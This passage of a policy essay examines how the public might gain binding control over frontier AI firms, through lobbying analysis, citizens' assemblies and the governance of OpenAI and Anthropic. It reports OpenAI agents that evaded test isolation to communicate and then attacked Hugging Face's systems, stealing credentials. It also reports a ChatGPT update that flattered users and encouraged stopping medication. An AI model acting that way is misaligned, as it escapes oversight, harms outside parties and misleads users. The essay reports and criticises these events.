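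AI firms have organised much as Olson would predict. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces more than $180 million in political giving before the midterms to a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors. Lobbying costs even less. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million on it in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). By September the company was valued at close to $1 trillion, so a policy that changed its value by 0.001 per cent would have made a difference of about $10 million, more than twice what it spent on lobbying in those six months.

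Olson's logic assumes that the firms want the same thing, but they do not. The $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which has called for binding rules on AI and funds a group that supported Bores. This partly solves the public's problem, because a company with a very large stake is paying for a campaign that many voters agree with, but it also gives the company a say in which rules the campaign demands. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. A movement that relies on Anthropic can probably press for safety tests, but would find it harder to press for a rule that stopped Anthropic from training its next model.

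### Who gets the meetings

The European Union publishes more about lobbying than most governments do, which makes it easier to see who has access to its officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 86 per cent of them with industry (*Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, 2023). Charities, academics and everyone else had the other 13 or 14. In the European Parliament, corporate interests had 66 per cent of members' meetings on AI that year, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

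A newer count, reported in AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, covers only the largest technology companies, which had 146 meetings between January and June 2025 and discussed AI in 58 of them. It gives no figure for civil society, so it cannot show whether the companies' share has changed. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) puts the technology industry's lobbying spending at about €151 million a year, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier. But LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026) finds that spending by the biggest corporate lobbyists across all industries has also risen by 50 per cent since 2020.

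Including more people does not necessarily correct the imbalance. Workshops on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had more than 1,000 participants. Two campaign groups still concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

Meeting counts measure access, not influence. Officials who write rules for AI need technical information that only the companies have, so they would meet the companies often even without lobbying. The companies also lost the largest argument of 2023, which was over whether to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy were blocking such rules when Corporate Europe Observatory published its figures, but the final AI Act included them. Lobbying may have weakened the rules, but the companies did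 not prevent them despite having 86 per cent of the meetings.

### Three conditions for challenging a decision

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public needs contestability to have real power over AI companies. Contestability is the ability of outsiders to challenge a decision and force those who made it to respond. Companies' consultations do not provide this, because the company chooses the questions and decides whether to accept the answers. Cohen and Suzor think contestability requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources.

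**Capability to organise.** People who object to an AI system can usually complain only one at a time. A user may be able to appeal a decision about their own account or request human review, but few procedures let a group challenge the system itself. Lawsuits are similarly limited because many courts require a claimant who has suffered a definite injury. The most serious complaint about frontier AI is that people could lose control of a future model, but nobody has suffered that injury yet, so in most courts nobody could sue to prevent it.

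Even when an automated system has victims, people challenging it may need to use many routes at once. Australia's government used a system known as robodebt to unlawfully demand repayments from welfare recipients. Critics of the system used direct complaints, a social media campaign, a whistle-blower's account, press coverage and class actions. An ombudsman and several Senate committees investigated, and a Royal Commission followed. Opponents of a frontier AI model have few comparable routes before its release.

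**Separation of powers.** Cohen and Suzor want several bodies, inside and outside a company, to be able to check one another. OpenAI appeared to have such an arrangement in 2023, when a non-profit board with a public-interest mission controlled its commercial business. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign and investors demanded his return, and the board gave in. Cohen and Suzor note that a body which can overrule another has little incentive to explain itself, and this board never gave clear reasons for the dismissal. They would prefer many partly independent checks, such as auditors the company cannot easily dismiss and engineers with professional duties.

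The US government's recent controls have a similar weakness, since one department could take Anthropic's models off the market without review by any other agency. Kornbluh's point about companies that own every layer of the industry also applies to checks by suppliers. Apple, Amazon and Google acted as a check on the social network Parler in 2021, when they removed it from their services after the attack on the US Capitol. Suppliers are much less likely to be able to check an AI developer that makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, as Google does.

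The new laws in California and New York rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, rather than on independent information. Cohen and Suzor accept that some self-reporting is unavoidable, since outside auditors in finance also depend on a company's internal records. As safeguards, they propose that auditors sell no other services to the companies they audit, that anyone be able to report harm to a public database, and that the public have a right to request company information, as it does with government documents. Few of these safeguards exist for frontier AI, as the secrecy over training code and the White House's testing framework shows.

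This condition makes it hard to treat knowledge and power as separate problems. People outside a company cannot form accurate beliefs about a model that only its developer has examined. They may need the power to force disclosure before they can learn how dangerous the model is, the reverse of the order in Segerie's belief funnel.

Cohen and Suzor take their conditions from democratic theory and experience in other industries. They don't claim to have shown that meeting these conditions gives the public control, and they say governments and companies still need to experiment.

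### Countervailing power, and whether it will last

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in 1952 that large companies are restrained by "countervailing power", which is held by organised groups on the other side, such as unions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply the idea to technology in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that people who control a new technology direct it toward their own aims, and that everyone else shares in the gains only when they are strong enough to demand a share. In Britain, industrial output grew for decades from the late eighteenth century while most workers' real wages hardly rose. Pay and conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, as workers formed unions and gained the vote, and as Parliament regulated factories.

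The economic historian Robert Allen instead explains the long stagnation of wages mainly by the economy's need for investment, which raised profits at the expense of wages until enough capital had accumulated. Wages also began to rise before most working men could vote. Countervailing power probably explains factory laws better than it explains wages, and a law on frontier AI has more in common with factory laws.

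Acemoglu and Johnson do not think organisation is enough. Their plan for redirecting AI also requires specific policies and a change in how people think about technology. They think beliefs matter because a group has to agree on what it wants before it can use its strength.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to think the public's strength is temporary. Companies and governments look after people partly because laws and elections make them, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A strike works because the employer loses output. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, the employer loses very little. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies' profits has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied than one that taxes their wages.

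Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses would reinforce one another. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, the owners of AI could buy more political influence and use it to remove the rules that protected everyone else. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. People could understand the process and still be unable to stop it, because each company and country that kept relying on human labour would fall behind its competitors.

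One problem with the argument is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections may also depend on governments needing people's cooperation, since a government that cancels an election today risks strikes and mutiny. Oil-rich states give this reply some support. Many live on oil revenue and allow their citizens little say, although Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. If AI has the same effect, the public should secure binding decision rights while employers and governments still need people's labour, because it may be unable to win them later.

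### Partisanship and the wrong target

A movement can make an issue partisan. When Who Decides launched, every politician who had contacted it was a Democrat, although Bores said he was open to anyone. Tomorrow Together's founders openly treat AI as an advantage for their party over the Republicans. If Republican voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, many may turn against it, as many did with climate policy.

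Support for regulation already differs by party, and the gap could widen. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Kornbluh cites, 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation. But a majority in both parties is still a good starting point, and some Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley, have criticised the industry. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic helps to fund to increase Republican support for AI safeguards. Most of the Republicans the group's network backed in November lost, so it has not yet shown that this approach works.

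Partisanship also has benefits. A party that adopts an issue can pass laws on it when it wins, whereas an issue that both parties mildly support may never become a priority for either. However, the other party may repeal those laws later. That risk would make partisanship a poor choice for a rule that has to last for decades, but a better one if the most important decisions will come in the next few years.

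Organised groups may also pursue goals that have little effect on frontier AI. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Yet union leaders opposed a moratorium on data centres, because their members in the building trades want the work. Their main complaints were about surveillance, discrimination and replacement on the job. A union might win on all of these without changing who makes decisions about training and release.

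Campaigns against data centres have the opposite problem, since they may stop construction without a plan for what AI companies should do instead. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), a Democratic congressional aide worried that simply condemning data centres would make the party look "myopic and one-sided".

Campaigners can reply, as Trippenbach and colleagues do, that everyday grievances can lead to laws that also cover larger dangers. The coalition behind the RAISE Act is evidence for this, since it ranged from AI policy groups to people concerned about chatbots in schools. But a coalition that agrees on a minimum will settle for what its least worried members accept. Building workers who need data centre jobs, for example, have no reason to oppose safety tests but would lose work if computing power were limited.

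## The view that citizens need a formal part in AI decisions

A campaign that defeats the AI companies on one decision has to win again on the next. Some political theorists and AI researchers therefore want to give forums of ordinary people a defined role in these decisions. They are trying to give the public a binding right to decide, so that its beliefs affect what happens, though most of the forums so far have had much less power than that.

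Supporters of this view object that elections give voters little say on specific questions about AI. Suppose voters face ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company may release a model that is good at hacking. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and two candidates can offer at most two of them, bundled with their positions on everything else. Elections are also slow. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, four months before the next general election. Polls can cover more subjects, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they indicate only broadly what regulation people would accept.

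Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that most choices about using AI should stay with the user. They see a stronger case for a collective decision when a choice affects people other than the user, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release. It fits all three criteria, since someone who has never used a chatbot would still suffer if a dangerous model escaped its developer's control.

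### From lottery to recommendation

The best-known forum of this kind is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one on AI in spring 2026.

An assembly starts with a question, usually set by the authority that convenes it. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats setting the question as part of the design, along with the budget, the timetable and the choice of whom to involve. Snohomish County asked how its government should use AI, if at all. According to Sanford (2026), in *The Newsfeed*, the idea came partly from a series of articles by two local news organisations, which had found local governments using AI without clear policies.

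The next step is the lottery, which normally has two rounds. Organisers invite several thousand randomly chosen households, and a few per cent typically accept. In the second round, organisers draw from those who accepted to form a group that matches the population on known traits. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that Snohomish used age, gender, background and place of residence. The second round cannot correct for traits nobody measured, such as a prior interest in AI.

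The members then spent three weekends discussing shared values, hearing from experts, weighing policy options and settling on recommendations, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The 35 covered subjects including privacy, transparency, environmental effects and human oversight.

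Finally, the authority responds. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), county councillors said they would consider adopting the recommendations into law, but they had not promised to adopt any.

The number of participants is unclear. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the work, while KNKX counted 29 members. Mehr Demokratie puts the work at about 40 hours, which would total 1,160 hours for 29 people or 1,600 for 40. New America's total of "more than 1,000" fits the lower figure better. If eleven members left, the group that voted may have resembled the county less closely than the group chosen by lottery.

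Advocates think choosing members by lottery also protects them from the pressures politicians face. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argues in Denizen's *Citizens' assemblies* that members don't have to seek re-election or finance a campaign, so lobbyists have far fewer ways to influence them. A super PAC could not threaten an assembly member as Leading the Future threatened Alex Bores, but it could still threaten the officials who receive the assembly's report. A company could also try to influence which experts brief the members.

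An assembly also makes widespread understanding of AI less important. Only the members have to learn about it, and they get time and expert help. But if nobody else cares about the result, the officials who convened the assembly can ignore it with few consequences.

### What the companies tried

AI companies began to run similar exercises in 2022. Later exercises have mostly followed the pattern of the early ones.

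Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a 2022 online forum where more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. They also held a 2023 forum on generative AI with about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. In 2025 Meta joined several other companies in a Stanford forum on AI agents. Ovadya and colleagues note that Meta's own forums on AI only inform policy and product decisions. It is hard to identify a decision at Meta that would have gone differently without the forums.

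In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot. In this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 short statements on an online platform and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's. Some statements were too vague to guide a model, such as one asking for AI to be more convenient. Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the popular statements and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause, which encouraged respect for the rights of disabled people, in training a model it released to customers. Anthropic does not appear to have run a second exercise of this kind.

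OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how the company gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team's guidelines for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information, won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. The grants produced prototypes rather than rules for ChatGPT, and OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models.

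For that team's first large study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each request. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates agreement with the Spec a little. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

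After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the study's proposals, deferred some and rejected others. In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had written or rated, as a research tool that does not bind OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's investments. Of the three companies, OpenAI has most clearly expanded the practice.

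Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* discusses the more ambitious idea of using chatbots to ask people what they want from AI. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. But even a survey that large would leave out people who avoid AI, and the company that runs the chatbot would still write the questions.

Apart from Meta's forum on bullying, these company exercises were about how AI systems should behave. None of the companies used them to ask whether it should train or release a more powerful model.

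### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for judging such exercises, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It measures how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Most decisions to train or release a model |
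| L1 | Advises when asked, on a question the authority sets | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's forums; OpenAI's grants and 2025 study; Snohomish County |
| L2 | Writes a full decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | None of these |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the agreed subject | None of these |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
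| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | None of these |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's project and Meta's forums at L1. By their definitions, OpenAI's exercises and the Snohomish assembly belong there too, because OpenAI and the county council each chose the question and could disregard the answer. Small changes in procedure would have moved some of these projects up. If Anthropic had fixed its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance, its project could have reached L2, and a binding promise to adopt the principles would have made it L3.

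The Oversight Board shows why a high level is not enough. Meta set up the board to hear appeals about posts the company removed, and its rulings on individual posts are binding. But the board was never meant to represent the public, and its broader policy advice is only L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also consider the quality of a process, including whether its members are representative and well informed. They warn that giving a poor process more power could commit an authority to a bad decision.

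The scale also does not rank decisions by importance. A binding ruling on one Facebook post scores higher than advice on whether to release a frontier model, although the advice could matter far more.

### Collective decisions at each stage of development

The company exercises mostly concerned one stage, adjusting a model's behaviour. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose making decisions collectively from the first plan for a system through to its daily use. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

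The proposed process starts with authorisation, when the people affected decide whether anyone should build AI for a particular purpose. They then have a say in what data developers collect, how workers label it, what kind of model developers build and what goals they train it towards. Later they help choose the values for fine-tuning and judge whether the finished system is good enough to deploy. After deployment, they can influence which information sources and principles the system uses. Where a choice is too technical for most people, advocacy groups or regulators could represent them.

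People could authorise a system by agreeing on minimum standards before development starts, rather than by a yes-or-no vote. The developer could then deploy the system only if it met them. For numerical standards, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five groups name the highest rate of wrongful rejections they would accept from software that screens job applications, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 per cent. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last group exaggerates and says 49, the average rises to 12 but the median is still 3, so groups have less reason to exaggerate when the median is used.

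Bachmann and colleagues also offer a way to test a finished system. They treat it as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is a request, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* affected groups, and *Y* is the system's output. Social choice theory supplies conditions that the function should meet:

- **Participation:** no group should get an output it likes less because it stated its preferences. A system could fail this by using what people reveal about themselves to pursue its own goal at their expense.
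- **Unanimity:** if every group prefers one possible output to another, the system should not produce the other.
- **Anonymity:** the system should treat all groups alike. A system that ignores everybody passes this test, so it is worth little alone.

Real AI systems are too complicated for anyone to prove that they always meet such conditions, so testers would count violations. To test participation, they would run the same requests with and without each group's preferences and record how often including those preferences made the group worse off. A regulator could use tests like these to find consultations that achieve nothing. However, an AI system's outputs vary at random, so a changed output would not by itself show that anyone had influenced it.

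Bachmann and colleagues propose a conceptual framework and do not test it on a real system. It suits a single-purpose tool better than a frontier model, because they assume that each use of a general-purpose system needs its own authorisation, and a frontier model has too many uses to vote on each one. They also leave the developer out of the *n* groups, since the developer chooses the form of *f*. The framework therefore provides a way to add up what people want, but no reason for the company to follow the result.

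### Reports after release

Some problems appear only when many people use a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think the public was lucky that time. The flattery affected almost everyone and people could post funny examples of it, so complaints spread quickly. A fault that affected only a small group might never have gone viral. At about the same time, Reddit users described how ChatGPT seemed to have drawn people into spiritual delusions over several weeks, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive action.

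Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, some of which would lead to action. They base the proposal on the US government's system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but an unusually high number of such reports is a reason to investigate.

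Combining reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also collects complaints from the public, but it sends each one to the bank concerned for an individual answer. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. By contrast, FairFare, a project that pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records, helped the drivers organise and led to legislation.

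A company that runs its own channel knows the most about its system and can fix it at once, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outside body such as a charity cannot change the system, but it can go to the press or the courts. Dai and colleagues found no such public channel in mainstream use for AI when they wrote.

They connect the idea to the consent of the governed. A democracy needs elections, but it also needs ways for citizens to object to what the elected government does. Reporting would give AI users a similar way to object after release, and it would support the contestability that Cohen and Suzor call for. If a company also promised to withdraw a model once certain reports passed a set rate, its users would have something close to a binding right. But people can only report harm that has already happened. A reporting channel could catch a model that flatters its users but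 would be little use against one its developer could no longer switch off.

### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

The main criticism of these exercises goes back at least to 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programmes, described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to manage people rather than listen to them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may be heard but cannot make officials act on what they say. Citizens have real power over the outcome only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

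*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that applied this to AI. Eric Corbett and colleagues found that most participatory AI work informs or consults people and seldom shares control with them. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed practitioners, and found that most participation came after developers had made the main design choices. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation takes people's time and ideas and gains credit for consulting them without giving them any power.

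OpenAI's 2025 study is open to this criticism. The company chose the requests that people saw and never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-level rules. A company would want much of this information anyway to make a product people like, so a critic could reasonably call the study market research. In its favour, OpenAI published its method and listed these weaknesses.

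Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice before they can safely hand over more power, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Their scale would also help outsiders catch a company that claims to be more democratic than it is. The need for practice is a fair defence of a first experiment, but it becomes a weaker defence each year that companies stay at the same level. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's exercises became more elaborate, but OpenAI kept the final say.

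Some researchers doubt that public participation can extend to frontier models at all. Elmqvist and colleagues mostly limit their framework to systems built on top of such models, because training one can cost more than a billion dollars, which no community could afford. Communities could still have a veto over frontier models even if the cost prevents them from building their own, just as a county board can refuse a data centre that it could not build itself.

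### When a result binds

For an assembly's result to bind, its members have to write something that others can carry out as it stands, such as "No release until an outside auditor approves" rather than "AI should be safe." The authority must also give up its veto before it knows the result, through a statute, a contract, a company's charter or another commitment that a court or someone else can enforce. Ovadya and colleagues add that outside watchdogs need enough power to make the authority keep its commitment.

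A leader's promise to act on citizens' proposals does not guarantee that they will be adopted. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people, who met for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had said he would pass their proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened others. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates government by lottery, more than 60 per cent of the proposals have now been implemented. In 2021, however, the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

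Michigan has gone further, on a subject unrelated to AI. A commission of 13 citizens draws the state's electoral districts. The state picks them at random from applicants, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five people from neither party. Their maps become law without the approval of the legislature or the governor. The first commission adopted its maps in 2021, and the state used them in the 2022 elections. When a federal court later threw out some districts around Detroit, the commission redrew them. The commission is smaller than a normal citizens' assembly and its members volunteer, but its decisions are binding. It would count as L4 because a new commission forms after every census.

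Voters took this power from Michigan's politicians in 2018 by amending the state constitution, after a volunteer campaign collected more than 400,000 signatures to put the change on the ballot. The case therefore supports the view that the public mainly lacks organisation, since citizens gained their formal role through an organised campaign. Because the role is formal, the campaign had to win only once, and citizens now draw the maps every ten years without having to mobilise again.

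An assembly with binding power would still be too slow for some decisions about AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that it could set limits in advance for officials who must act quickly, and later review whether they acted legitimately. If an assembly had already decided when the government may withdraw a model from the market, the Commerce Department could have issued its order of June 2026 just as quickly, and people could have checked the order against a public standard.

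*Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes using government purchasing to give an assembly's decisions force. A randomly selected council would choose a small set of "constitutions", the documents that specify an AI model's values, and a developer would have to adopt one to get federal contracts. This would influence developers more than a survey because refusing would cost them money. However, it would not bind a developer willing to forgo federal contracts, and a constitution governs how a model behaves but not whether a company may train it.

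In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that AI companies and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and that inspectors engaged by the companies cannot create that trust. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, as a witness that all sides could believe. Michigan's commission works because it has the backing of a state constitution that courts enforce. A global assembly would have no such backing, so its decisions would bind only the companies and governments that had agreed to obey them.

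## The view that control has to reach inside the companies

A citizens' assembly or a regulator can overrule a company only on decisions it knows about, and AI companies make many of their most important decisions before outsiders hear of them. Some people therefore want to change who runs the companies, as well as the rules the companies must follow. They argue that owners, directors and staff decide what to build and test, usually before outside rules are in place.

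An accident at OpenAI in 2026 supports their view. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the company's restructuring, describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to communicate during tests that should have kept them apart. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement.

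A rule about releasing models would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released these models. Only people inside the company could have stopped the tests in time, and they didn't because they misjudged the danger.

Outsiders might gain some control over decisions like these through a company's charter, through its workers, or through public ownership.

### Who appoints the directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. Each company therefore has a second body that is supposed to protect its purpose.

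At OpenAI this body is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. It owns 26 per cent of the company and holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove every director. OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped that plan in May 2025, after campaigners objected and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, held talks with the company.

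The two officials then set conditions for the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' profits, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to find at least one more director who was not on the company's board. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

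Under the agreement, the attorney general cannot veto such a change but could use the 21 days to prepare a lawsuit, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so these terms are the closest the public has come to a right to make binding decisions inside a frontier AI company. The terms came about because people organised to object and because officials already had legal authority over charities. No comparable official had that authority over Anthropic, which was never a charity.

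Soon after the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is now some evidence against this. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody in the company had resisted. But OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee.

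The committee's capacity is also in doubt. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to know when to step in. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the earlier failures.

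In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's AI testing centre, to its board and the committee. This met the condition requiring another independent director, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year. Those nine therefore have to supervise themselves. The law professor Ellen Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (quoted in Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

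### What Anthropic sold to the public

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. It has five trustee seats, one of which was empty in October 2026, when the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

In November 2026 Anthropic began selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock with very different rights:

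| Class | Who holds it | What holders vote on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public and the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
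| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The "general matters" include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even a public pension fund that bought every Class A share would lose a vote to the founders by 50.1 to 49.9. The offering let the public share in Anthropic's profits, a kind of democratisation that gives the public no say in decisions.

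It also strengthened the founders against investors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders keep their 50.1 per cent even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

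Founders with this much voting power can resist investors who want a model released early, but they are also harder to restrain. Cohen and Suzor give the example of Uber, whose co-founder Travis Kalanick had extra votes and controlled three board seats through years of scandals, until the board diluted his power in 2017. At Anthropic, the four directors chosen by the trustees can outvote the founders' three, a safeguard that Uber lacked. But the trustees can't tell those four how to vote, and if one of them sides with the founders' three, the trust loses.

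Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", meaning the trustees. He had seen nothing in it that explicitly left it to the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. OpenAI's foundation likewise fills its own vacancies.

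Under the two charters, final authority belongs to 22 people (11 foundation directors, four trustees and seven founders). The public could not replace any of them, even if it disagreed with all 22. A defender could say that this is an advantage, since people who never face an election can take unpopular decisions, as judges do. Perhaps their decisions will be wise for humanity, but the public would still have no control over them.

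### Five days in November 2023

The failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 tested the formal authority of OpenAI's board. On 17 November four of the six directors voted him out, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

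Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the directors had not won over the staff, and they gave them no detailed reasons afterwards. A law firm's review later found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. They could not make the dismissal last, however, because the company could not operate without the people who objected.

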